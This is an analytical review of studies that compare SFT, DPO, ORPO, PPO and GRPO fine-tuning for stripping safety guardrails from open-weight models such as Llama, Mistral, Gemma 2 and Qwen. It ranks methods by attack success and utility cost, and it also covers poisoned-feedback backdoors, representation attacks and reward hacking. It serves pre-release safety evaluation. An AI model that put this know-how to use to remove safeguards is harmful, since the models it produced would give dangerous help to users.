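The broadest comparison of the two approaches is a July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. In the abstract, they call ORPO, a preference method, the most effective of the six methods they tried for removing guardrails. ORPO did have the best average over their four models, but ordinary SFT did about as well or better on three of them. ORPO led on average because it worked on the fourth, Google's Gemma 2, while most forms of SFT did not. DPO, the better-known preference method, did poorly, but it may not have been tested fairly.

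In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches, which they called reverse supervised fine-tuning and reverse preference optimisation. They showed that such training can steer capable open models towards harmful content even without a manually compiled harmful dataset.

### Six methods on four models

Zhang and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B (Meta), Mistral 7B (Mistral AI), GLM-4 9B (Zhipu AI) and Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind) each on 390 harmful questions, 30 in each of 13 categories. Every question was paired with a compliant answer, and DPO and ORPO training also used a refusal. An appendix adds results for SFT on all the weights. The DPO and ORPO runs trained the same kind and size of adapter as the LoRA runs, so the results for these three methods come closest to a comparison of training objectives.

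The test used 1,900 other questions from four public benchmarks, excluding any too close in meaning to the training questions. Hate speech (484) and illegal activity (288) are the largest groups, but 255 questions ask for legal, financial or health advice, a milder harm. Three models (Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini) judged each answer by majority vote. According to one sentence in the appendix, however, an answer counted as unsafe only if "more than two" of the three judges called it unsafe, which would mean all of them. This stricter rule would lower the figures, but it would apply to every method.

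The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, and the average score on four utility tests. The column that excludes Gemma 2 was recalculated from the published figures.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | All four | Without Gemma 2 | Utility, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 37.7 | 74.7 |
| SFT, LoRA | 73.6 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 8.9 | 59.0 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
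| SFT, QLoRA | 68.2 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 10.9 | 54.6 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
| SFT, AdaLoRA | 75.9 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 2.4 | 50.1 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| SFT, IA3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 74.4 |
| SFT, all weights | 73.7 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 51.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 | not given |
| DPO | 41.5 | 59.6 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 75.7 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | 77.4 | 68.9 | 79.6 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 73.6 |

ORPO has the highest average across the four models but comes first on only one. AdaLoRA beats it on Llama 3.1 by three answers out of 1,900, and SFT on all the weights leads on Mistral and GLM-4. DPO has the second-lowest average. The paper's discussion places DPO in a second tier with success rates of 48% to 59%, but the table lists it at 41.6%.

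### The average without Gemma 2

ORPO's lead comes from Gemma 2, where it produced 1,343 more unsafe answers than LoRA. It produced 42 more than LoRA on Llama 3.1, but 13 fewer on Mistral and 122 fewer on GLM-4. Out of 5,700 answers across those three models, ORPO produced 93 fewer unsafe ones than LoRA and 206 fewer than SFT on all the weights.

The published average isn't wrong, but it summarises the four models poorly because one of them, Gemma 2, behaves so differently. For a model outside the study, whether it resembles Gemma 2 or the other three would be a better guide to ORPO's effect than the average.

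The smaller gaps don't support a ranking in the other direction either. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model and method, with no spread across repeated runs. Gong and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B trained with LoRA was between 3.5 and 8.1 points, depending on the dataset. Their test had only 50 questions, which probably accounts for some of that spread. Even so, a two-point difference on Llama 3.1 is too small to mean much. The gap of more than six points between LoRA and ORPO on GLM-4 is more likely to be real, though a second run would help confirm it.

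The stronger methods may also be hitting the same limit. On Llama 3.1 and Mistral, LoRA, AdaLoRA, ORPO and SFT on all the weights finish between 72.6% and 79.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that successful attacks produce much the same profile of unsafe answers across categories, whatever the base model or method. They attribute that profile to the training data, and a different dataset did produce a different one. If the training data imposes the limit, several methods could score about the same even if one of them would go further with other data. On these two models, the test can separate methods that work from methods that don't, but it gives little evidence about how the working methods rank.

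### The second dataset

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 100 examples from the 2023 Shadow Alignment study, adding a refusal to each so that DPO and ORPO could use them. With this weaker attack, the average over all models and methods fell from 52% to 44%. ORPO again scored highest at 61%, followed by LoRA at 48% and QLoRA at 47%. The other three methods had little effect.

This independently supports the headline finding in one respect. ORPO took Gemma 2 from 2% to 54% where every other method failed, so the result on that model does not depend on one set of training data.

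ORPO has no clear advantage on the second dataset for the other three models. Its average without Gemma 2, where it reached 54%, is about 63%. The paper reports that LoRA was not effective on Gemma 2 in this experiment but gives no exact figure. If LoRA left Gemma 2 near its starting 2%, LoRA's average for the other three models is also about 63%. If LoRA raised Gemma 2 to 9%, as it did with the first dataset, that average is about 61%. Either way, excluding Gemma 2 removes most of ORPO's 13-point lead.

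### What made the difference on Gemma 2

Gemma 2 answered 41 of the 1,900 questions unsafely before any further training. LoRA raised that to 169, and none of the parameter-efficient SFT variants exceeded 208. DPO raised it to 429, SFT on all the weights to 975, and ORPO to 1,512.

A natural explanation is that Gemma 2 refuses very firmly and that ORPO works better against firm refusals. ORPO's preference term pushes harder against a refusal the more probable it is, while SFT lowers refusal only as a side effect. DPO also trains explicitly against refusals, and its result fits this explanation. On this model, it is well below ORPO's but at least twice that of any parameter-efficient SFT variant.

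GLM-4 doesn't fit this explanation well. It had the second-lowest success rate before training, at 24.8%, so ORPO should have had some advantage there too, but it did worse against LoRA on GLM-4 than on any other model. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the share of questions a model refuses is only a rough guide to how much probability it puts on each refusal. But the explanation then rests on Gemma 2 alone, and Google has not published enough about that model's safety training for outsiders to say what sets it apart.

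Zhang and colleagues argue that the objective is the key factor and that training more parameters is not enough, because ORPO with LoRA reached 79.6% on Gemma 2 while SFT on all the weights reached 51.3%, even though ORPO changed less than 1% as many parameters. The first claim is reasonable, but the choice of parameters also matters. In the same table, SFT rises from 8.9% with LoRA to 51.3% with all the weights, a gain of about 42 points with the same objective. Switching from SFT to ORPO under LoRA adds about 71 points. The paper gives neither the training settings nor the utility scores for the run on all the weights, so it is hard to know whether 51.3% is near the best that SFT can do.

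The LoRA and ORPO runs also differ in more than their objective. ORPO had the refusals as extra data and used a different software library and learning rate. Running ORPO with the weight on its preference term set to zero would settle most of this, because that is SFT with the same software, learning rate and adapter as the ORPO runs. If Gemma 2 kept its guardrails in that experiment, the preference term would explain ORPO's success.

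### Did DPO have a fair trial?

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues largely kept their software's default settings, so the SFT methods ran at a learning rate nearly seven times that of DPO and ORPO. With smaller updates, a run can end before the model has learned all it could from the data, so DPO's 41.6% may reflect too little training as well as the limits of the method.

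Two results suggest that the low learning rate may not fully explain DPO's poor performance. ORPO worked with the same learning rate, training pairs and adapter. DPO also remained largely ineffective at every training set size, from one question per category to 30. The number of passes over the data was the same each time, so the largest set gave about thirty times as many updates as the smallest, which should have helped considerably if DPO had only been learning slowly.

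Still, ORPO's success at a low learning rate doesn't prove that the rate was adequate for DPO. DPO's push can fade while the model still refuses often, as in the toy case, and ORPO's imitation term doesn't have that weakness. How soon DPO's push fades depends on both $\beta$ and the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't tune these for each method, so their result is best read as a finding about DPO with default settings.

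The unequal rates could also have distorted the SFT results, in the opposite direction. Gong and colleagues found that LoRA with an excessive learning rate can damage a model so badly that it no longer produces anything useful, and the attack success rate may then fall to nearly zero. It seems unlikely that LoRA failed on Gemma 2 for this reason, because the model lost only three points of utility, the smallest loss LoRA caused on any of the four models.

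It is unclear how well DPO and ORPO represent preference optimisation in general. ORPO's imitation term and its lack of a reference model could each explain why it did so much better than DPO. Testing SimPO would help to separate these explanations, because it also drops the reference model but has no imitation term. KTO would provide a different check, because it keeps a reference model but learns from single answers marked as good or bad rather than pairs. Neither was among the six methods, and the table gives no basis for guessing how they would perform.

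### The cost in utility

ORPO preserved utility better than LoRA. LoRA lowered the average score on four tests (general knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and physical common sense) by 6.2 points, compared with 1.1 for ORPO. On Llama 3.1, LoRA lowered the score by 8.7 points, while ORPO raised it slightly. On GLM-4, the losses were 8.7 points with LoRA and 0.4 with ORPO. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where LoRA lowered the score by 4.2 points and ORPO by 3.1.

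Part of LoRA's loss comes from the format of the answers. On BoolQ, a reading test, the LoRA-trained Llama 3.1 ignored the required format in 21.6% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 66.1%. If every misformatted answer counted as wrong, the model was right on 84.4% of the others, close to its old score. It could evidently still read the passages but had become worse at following instructions on how to answer. For users this is still damage, though less serious than lost knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report that the other models didn't have this formatting problem, so it doesn't explain GLM-4's equally large loss. More than 16 points of GLM-4's loss came from a single test of physical common sense.

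The apparent gains in utility are less certain. DPO raised average utility by one point, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing guardrails may restore abilities that safety training had restricted, but the evidence for this is weak. Nearly all of the gain comes from the mathematics test, which seems to have had only 64 questions, because every published mathematics score is a multiple of one sixty-fourth. Each question would then be worth about 1.6 points, and DPO's gain on the test would amount to ten more correct answers across the four models, eight of them from Mistral.

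How much utility should count against harmfulness is a matter of judgement. Gong and colleagues combine the two in what they call a misalignment score:

$$\text{score}=\text{ASR}^{\,0.3}\times\text{ACC}^{\,0.7}$$

ACC is the average accuracy on ordinary tasks, and both figures are percentages. Because the score multiplies the two, a model that complies with every request but fails at ordinary tasks scores close to zero, and so does a capable model that always refuses. The exponents give more weight to ACC.

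This formula puts ORPO ahead of LoRA, the table's most comparable pair, on all four models. Leaving out Gemma 2, the scores are 76.7 to 69.4 on Llama 3.1, 67.2 to 66.6 on Mistral and 75.0 to 71.2 on GLM-4. ORPO also stays ahead with equal exponents, but LoRA leads on Mistral and GLM-4 if the exponents are reversed so that harmfulness gets 0.7. On Llama 3.1, AdaLoRA matches ORPO on both harmfulness and utility, with an SFT objective and no refusals in its data. ORPO's utility advantage is therefore over LoRA in particular, and it doesn't show that SFT necessarily loses more utility than preference optimisation.

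Gong and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. LoRA changed Llama-2-7B's accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.2 points, even on datasets that raised its attack success rate from 2% to about 90%. Gong and colleagues used different settings for each model, method and dataset size, while Zhang and colleagues relied on defaults, and this may have limited the damage to the models. The tests also differed. Gong and colleagues' evaluation toolkit normally compares the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answers, so a model's score doesn't fall if it can no longer format its replies correctly.

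### SFT against attacks without preference pairs

Gong and colleagues call SFT the most potent attack in their study, but they compared it with three rather different ways of getting past a model's guardrails, none of which was a preference method. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the headline finding about ORPO.

The simplest method was to change the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message, which leaves the weights unchanged. Another was model editing, which looks for the part of the network that produces a particular response and rewrites it. The third was their own method, SSRA (Self-Supervised Representation Attack). It uses harmful requests, but no harmful answers, to train the model to represent a harmful request internally much as it would an everyday one. The model then tends to respond as if the request were harmless.

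The full set of tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral 7B (an earlier version than the one in the table above) and Beaver-7B, whose safety training used only RLHF. The best SFT runs raised the attack success rate from 2% to about 91% on Llama-2-7B, from 40% to 87% on Beaver and from 64% to 95% on Mistral. SSRA came fairly close on Llama-2-7B, with 79% in its standard form and 83% in a variant. Model editing worked on Llama-2-7B but did little to the other two except make them less capable.

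They then tried one representative attack of each kind on three more models. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Before | System prompt | Model editing | SSRA | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.0 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 68.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 80.0 |

SFT ranks first on all three models. It leads the runner-up by 18 points on Llama-3-8B but by only 6 or 7 on the other two. With 50 test questions, 6 points is three answers, so SFT's consistent lead across the models is more convincing than its result on any one of them. The absolute levels are also uncertain, because human judges and the automatic classifier disagreed about the same 50 sets of answers from the unmodified Mistral. The judges found 76% harmful and the classifier found 64%.

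Methods are hard to rank on a model with a weak guardrail, such as Mistral. One hostile system prompt, with no training, took it from 64% to 90%, within five points of the best SFT run. None of the system prompts worked on Llama-2-7B, which started at 2%. Differences between methods tend to show up on models that refuse firmly, as they did with Gemma 2.

The two studies largely agree on the variants of SFT. In both, LoRA is among the strongest and usually does about as well as training all the weights, though Gemma 2 is a major exception. IA3 is generally weaker. Both studies also find wide variation within SFT. When Gong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same 100 examples with seven ways of choosing which parameters to update, the increase in attack success ranged from 45 to 86 points. By comparison, the largest gap between ORPO and LoRA is under seven points among the three models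 where the two are close in Zhang and colleagues' table.

### Which results hold, and on which models

ORPO's advantage is well supported on Gemma 2 9B, where it was very large with each of two training sets. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, ORPO and LoRA can't be distinguished by how many harmful answers they produce, and on GLM-4 9B LoRA did better. SFT has the broader record. It was highly effective on every other model in the two studies, given a suitable method for choosing which parameters to train. The evidence for DPO covers only default settings on four models, where it was a weak attack on three and a partial one on Gemma 2.

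In pre-release testing, the choice of method matters most when the first result is reassuring. An assessor who tried only the four parameter-efficient SFT variants on Gemma 2 would have reported a success rate of at most 10.9% and could easily have concluded that the guardrails were robust. But an attacker with the weights can use whichever method works best. Under the most successful method for each, the four models reach 75.9%, 79.2%, 80.1% and 79.6%, so Gemma 2 is about as vulnerable as the others.

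## Is reinforcement learning more effective than supervised fine-tuning?

Two fairly large studies compared RL with SFT on the same models, and in both, RL produced a larger share of harmful answers on every model. The size of the difference is less clear. It ranges from one percentage point to nearly eighteen, and much of it depends on whether an answer has to be complete to count as harmful. RL seems to have a larger advantage in keeping the model competent. Some SFT runs cut a model's score in school mathematics by more than half, while RL barely lowered it. But SFT did this only in some experiments, even with the same model, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

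### PPO and poisoned feedback

Both studies mainly used GRPO. Researchers worried earlier about the misuse of PPO, which is older than GRPO, but they have rarely compared it directly with SFT.

The early work assumed an attacker with little power. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the labels that people give to answers during RLHF. The finished model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a secret trigger, which makes it comply with any request. Tampering with as little as 0.5% of the labels corrupted the reward model, but the attacker had to tamper with a larger share for the backdoor to survive PPO, probably more than anyone could manage in practice. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that buys its labels from outside, but not for open-weight models, because whoever retrains one controls the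 entire reward.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, credit Rosati and colleagues with first exploring RL as a way to remove guardrails. They report that Rosati and colleagues trained models towards unsafe behaviour with PPO and DPO, which *HarmRLVR* classes as RL, and found that this could do more harm than SFT. Feng and colleagues describe the same experiments as preliminary.

Few published figures compare PPO with SFT on the same models and tests. Feng and colleagues provide some, because they tested their defence against several RL attacks, including PPO, and also measured each attack's effect on undefended models. Across three models and two harmfulness tests, PPO was more effective than the best SFT run in five of the six pairings, by about 5 to 13 points. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, 42.8% of answers were unsafe after PPO and 44.0% after SFT. PPO and GRPO were within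 six points of each other in every pairing, so the choice between them doesn't seem to matter much here.

Other studies sometimes cited as evidence for RL did not compare it with SFT for removing refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. The researchers used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They report using only RL to remove refusals. They briefly tried SFT to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, but found it minimally effective.

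In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used RL through a commercial training service to retrain gpt-oss-20b, raising its harmfulness score on HarmBench from 0.25 to 79.2. They also repeat earlier papers' claim that harmful RL compromises safety more severely than SFT, but they did not compare the two in this experiment. Both studies show that RL is enough to remove a model's guardrails, but neither shows whether it works better than SFT.

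### GRPO against SFT at three learning rates

Feng and colleagues ran the more informative comparison with GRPO. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) and Ministral-8B (Mistral AI), using similar computing budgets for the two methods. Because SFT is sensitive to the learning rate, they tried three rates on each model. They ran RL only at their software's default rate, so if anything SFT had more chances to do well.

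The harmfulness tests were HarmBench, with 400 requests, and StrongREJECT, with 313. A classifier marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and a second judge, a large language model, graded how much real help the answer gave on a scale from 0 to 10. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics. WMDP-evil, which the team built, takes multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and rewords them so that the person asking plainly means harm. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent except for the help score:

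| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Help given on HarmBench (0–10) | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| SFT, lowest rate | 22.8 | 30.0 | 5.4 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| SFT, middle rate | 38.3 | 65.5 | 7.5 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| SFT, highest rate | 44.0 | 68.1 | 7.0 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 78.6 | 9.0 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

On HarmBench, GRPO leads the best SFT run by one point (180 unsafe answers against 176), a gap that chance alone could explain. Scores may also be near the test's ceiling. Four RL algorithms on the two Qwen models all finished between 42.8% and 47.8%, and GRPO took the larger Qwen2.5-14B to 45.5%. If the classifier seldom marks more than about 45% of a Qwen model's HarmBench answers as unsafe, whatever the training, the test can't measure the difference between two strong methods. On StrongREJECT, GRPO leads by more than ten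 points (246 answers against 213), which is too large a gap to attribute to chance in the sampling of answers.

GRPO also scored higher for help, with 9.0 against 7.0 for the SFT run that came within a point of it on HarmBench. These scores need some care, because the judge gave the untouched model 4.2 even though the classifier found fewer than 8% of its answers unsafe. The judge was evidently giving credit to many answers that the classifier labelled harmless. Still, the same judge graded every run, and it gave GRPO higher help scores than any SFT run on both tests, for all three models.

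The largest difference is in mathematics. GRPO did not change Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score, while the two SFT runs that removed most of the guardrail reduced it from 89.4% to 33.2% and 49.4%. Only the mildest SFT run kept the score high, and it left much of the guardrail in place. Feng and colleagues conclude that RL can remove the guardrail while keeping the model capable, and that SFT cannot do both.

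Ministral-8B behaved differently from the two Qwen models. SFT at the lowest learning rate already reached 42.8% on HarmBench and 69.0% on StrongREJECT, close to what it achieved at any learning rate. Accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 73.0% to 74.2%, while the model lost about three points on a harder mathematics test and four on MMLU-Pro. GRPO reached 56.5% on HarmBench and 83.7% on StrongREJECT, a larger lead over SFT than on the other models. RL's advantage on Ministral was therefore mainly in harmfulness, whereas on Qwen2.5-7B the two methods were sometimes close on harmfulness but far apart on capability.

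WMDP-evil is meant to test whether a model can still use its knowledge after its guardrails are removed. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The untouched model's 15.0% presumably reflects refusals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.8% after SFT at the highest rate and 65.3% after GRPO. Because the SFT model complies with most requests, its below-chance score probably means it can no longer give usable answers to such questions. The paper reports that RL improves on SFT by 50.1% on this test, averaged over the three models with SFT at the middle rate. Measured against the best SFT run for each model, the average improvement is still about 37%.

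The pattern held when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA. RL reached 45.0% on HarmBench and 77.6% on StrongREJECT, and kept GSM8K at 87.8%. The better of two SFT runs reached 41.0% and 66.5%, but its GSM8K score fell to 35.0%. GRPO's StrongREJECT result for Qwen2.5-3B is published as 72.5% in one table and 75.5% in two others, but both figures are higher than SFT's 65.2%.

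### Five more models, and DPO

Liu and colleagues compared SFT with a version of GRPO they had adapted to remove guardrails. They used five models, including two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They tested the models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 from HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built in 2023. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the success rate averaged over the two tests and accuracy averaged over three ordinary tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories, and GSM8K), all in per cent.

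| Model | Success before | Success, SFT | Success, RL | Mean HEx-PHI grade, SFT | Mean HEx-PHI grade, RL | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8 | 84.3 | 96.9 | 4.75 | 4.93 | 78.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 87.2 | 97.8 | 4.80 | 4.95 | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 4.62 | 4.89 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
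| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 4.77 | 4.92 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 89.7 | 94.1 | 4.71 | 4.83 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |

RL's success rate averages 96.0% across the five models, compared with 85.0% for SFT. RL leads on every model, by margins ranging from 4 points on Qwen3 to 15 on Qwen2.5. Its effect on accuracy is much less uniform than the headline claim of preserved capabilities suggests, and it lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by nearly six points. SFT substantially reduced accuracy only on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. On the other three models, it left accuracy roughly unchanged or raised it.

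Liu and colleagues also tried DPO on Llama-3, pairing each harmful answer used for SFT with a refusal, and it succeeded 42.4% of the time. They note that the DPO model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. This looks very much like the leak towards the vague reply in the toy example. The low success rate also fits DPO's weak results in the six-method comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but the doubt raised there applies here too, because Liu and colleagues describe tuning only SFT and RL.

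They did search for good SFT settings, trying three learning rates on Llama-3 and keeping the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the highest harmfulness. They picked the RL checkpoint by the same rule. Because they selected checkpoints using the same tests they reported, both sets of figures are probably slightly inflated.

The search also shows that SFT can be unstable. In one tuning run on Llama-3, the success rate on HEx-PHI peaked at 74.7% and then fell to 58.7% as training continued. The checkpoint in the main results was trained at the same learning rate for even more passes over the data, yet it scored 79.3%. This 20-point difference between two similar runs is larger than RL's lead on any of the five models. RL could fail too, and one badly chosen setting reduced both its success rate on Llama-3 and the model's accuracy to zero. Among the working variants, one reached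 87.2%, only three points above SFT.

### Complete answers and partial ones

The success rates understate how thoroughly SFT removed the guardrails. On Llama-3, RL's success rate on HEx-PHI is 94.7% and SFT's is 79.3%, but their mean grades are 4.93 and 4.75 out of 5. The rates differ more than the grades because only a 5 counts as a success. An answer that contains explicitly prohibited material but doesn't fully carry out the request gets a 4, which counts as a failure, just as a refusal does.

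The published figures imply that the SFT model refused at most four of the 300 requests outright. It got a 5 on 238 requests and a lower grade on 62. Since its mean grade was 4.75, those 62 answers fell short of 5 by about 75 points in total. Each fell short by at least one point, which leaves only around 13 points for grades below 4. A refusal, graded 1, uses three of those points, so there can have been at most four refusals, and at least 286 answers must have received a 4 or a 5. If a 4 counted as success, SFT would score at least 95.3% and RL at most 99.3%, so RL's lead would shrink from 15 percentage points to four or less.

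SFT removed Llama-3's refusals almost as completely as RL did, but RL was better at making the model carry out the request in full. According to Liu and colleagues, SFT models often keep disclaimers or avoid a direct answer even when they produce harmful content, whereas RL models answer harmful requests as they would routine questions. This difference matters very little in judging whether the guardrail survived, though it may matter a good deal to someone who wants to use the answer.

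The test also favoured RL on this difference. The grader that supplied the training reward used the same five descriptions as the judge in the final test, and only the top one earned the full reward. The grader and the judge were different language models, so RL can't simply have learned the judge's quirks. But it did learn to write the kind of answer that the test rewards, while SFT only copied examples.

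The judge, GPT-4o mini, seems reliable enough at distinguishing a 4 from a 5. Human raters checked 50 answers, including 20 that it had graded 4 or 5, and placed only two of those 20 on the other side of the line between the two grades. It is unknown whether the gap would be as wide under a different reward scheme.

The other large study, by Feng and colleagues, is less open to this objection because its reward came from a small classifier trained on safe and unsafe answers, not from either of the final judges. The researchers kept the reward and the judges separate because they had seen cases of reward hacking, in which a model learns to write text that earns a high reward although people would consider it harmless. RL still did better on the help scores, which were not used in its training.

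Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and with SFT, and both methods scored close to the maximum on a scale from 1 to 5. They then applied a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if the model complies and the content is sound. On Qwen, 56.2% of requests passed after RL and 54.0% after SFT. The RL model complied more often (74.4% against 67.3%), but a smaller share of its compliant answers was sound.

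On Llama-3.1, the same measure gave 66.4% for RL and 30.9% for SFT, but SFT had severely damaged the model's general ability. Its GSM8K score had fallen from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its score on a coding test from 68.3% to zero. Hossain and colleagues disqualify attacks that reduce general ability too much, so the SFT run would almost certainly not count as a successful attack under their rule.

Kabir and Tiganj report that RL reached near-maximum harmfulness quickly, whereas they had to decide when to stop SFT. If they stopped early, the model complied noticeably less than after RL, and if they continued, it deteriorated. They did not fully match the learning rates or the number of updates, or repeat the runs, and they accept that some of the damage may come from how they ran the optimisation rather than from the SFT objective. The result shows that SFT can badly damage Llama-3.1, but not how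 well SFT works on that model when training goes well. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with SFT, and its score for open-ended conversation stayed at 7.8 out of 10, about the same as before training.

### Where the SFT answers came from

SFT trains a model to write like its examples, so comparing SFT with RL partly means comparing those examples with what the model would have written by itself. The two large studies used examples from very different sources.

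Feng and colleagues used BeaverTails, a public dataset intended for safety research. According to *BeaverTails* (2023), the release they used has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs built on 7,774 distinct questions, most of which have three different answers. Human annotators labelled each pair as harmful or not, but a harmful answer can still be a poor one. *Granite Guardian* (2024) and *Representation Noising* (2024) both identify the model that wrote the answers as Alpaca-7B, an early chat model from 2023 that is much less capable than Qwen2.5-7B. SFT on these answers trains the stronger model to imitate the weaker one, which RL did not require.

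This could account for some of Feng and colleagues' results. A model imitating Alpaca-7B would score lower for helpfulness than Qwen2.5-7B at its most compliant. Imitating a weaker model might also lower its maths scores, since GSM8K problems require several steps of careful working. The paper is inconsistent about how much data SFT used. In the main text, SFT and RL use the same dataset, but an appendix lists nearly four times as many examples for SFT. The reported number of training steps fits the smaller figure. SFT had plenty of examples either way, so their quality is the more likely problem.

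SFT reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary tasks far more in one study than in the other, although both teams updated all of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues took their SFT answers from an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a newer and much larger model than Alpaca-7B. With these answers, average accuracy on three ordinary tasks went from 87.9% to 87.7%. GSM8K was one of the three, and the model must have scored at least 63% on it to produce that average, even with perfect scores on the other two. With the BeaverTails answers, the two SFT runs that did most to remove the guardrail reduced the model's GSM8K accuracy to 33% and 49%.

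Answer quality doesn't explain all of these differences. The gentlest SFT run by Feng and colleagues used the same Alpaca answers and kept GSM8K at 87.6%, so training on weak answers doesn't always do damage. Training on good answers still can. SFT on the Gemma answers cut Llama-3's GSM8K score from 81.3% to 51.6%, a drop partly hidden by the three-task average of 66.1%, while RL raised the score to 84.8%. Yet the same SFT model lost only one point on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, going from 29.4% to 28.4%. A model that had forgotten its arithmetic should have lost more. The GSM8K loss may have more to do with how the model sets out its answers, as happened with the LoRA-trained Llama 3.1 on a reading test in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

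The two studies also differ in data quantity and training settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the answers. The comparison does show that the cost of SFT varies greatly with how a team carries it out. RL's cost was more stable across these experiments, with Llama-3.1 as the main exception.

Research on adding safety to models supports the same conclusion. *Beyond SFT* (2025) describes training two reasoning models on STAR-1, a set of safety examples. IBM's Granite model was safer at first, but the DeepSeek model overtook it after training. The paper attributes this to the examples being closer in style to what models derived from DeepSeek already write. If SFT depends this much on how well the examples match the model, the results of a study with one set of examples reflect that match as well as the method.

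### When the model writes the answers for both methods

A fairer comparison would also use model-generated answers for SFT. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates many answers, a checker discards the bad ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Both methods then learn from the same model's answers but use them differently. GRPO also learns from the bad answers, and it samples new ones as the model changes.

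*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO, an RL method, by training a small Qwen model to solve counting problems, a harmless task. Both methods used the same prompts and the same checker, and the team recorded its predictions before any training. GRPO scored between 8.4 and 10.9 points higher, depending on the set of prompts. Contrary to the team's expectation, a carefully chosen set of prompts did not help SFT. Repeating the cycle of writing answers, checking them and retraining three times closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. In that setting, at least, RL kept most of its advantage when the answers came from the same source.

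Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for guardrail removal, and the counting result may not carry over. It comes from one artificial task and one base model, with three runs for each method. More importantly, the counting model had to improve at something it did badly, whereas a safety-trained model can usually write the harmful answer already and only has to be trained not to refuse. SFT does this well, judging by how few of the Llama-3 answers can have been refusals, so RL has less room to improve on it.

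## How much data, computing power and parameter access does each method need?

For models of up to about 20 billion parameters, no method needs much data or computing power. Researchers have removed guardrails with 13 examples, with ten prompts and even with a single prompt, and most of the published training times are a few GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The methods differ more in the kind of resources they need than in the amount. SFT and preference optimisation need prewritten answers, while RL needs computing time and a grader. The usual figures, the number of examples and the running time, don't fully measure either set of requirements.

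### Training a small part of the model

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store each weight, its gradient and, with the usual optimiser, two running averages. In common number formats that comes to about 12 bytes per weight, or 96 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, not counting intermediate results. Parameter-efficient methods avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small added set, called an adapter.

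LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common. A language model consists largely of matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ the output, $\alpha$ a scaling constant and $r$ the rank, a small number that the user chooses. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 0.4% as many. But $BA$ can then change the output in at most eight independent directions.

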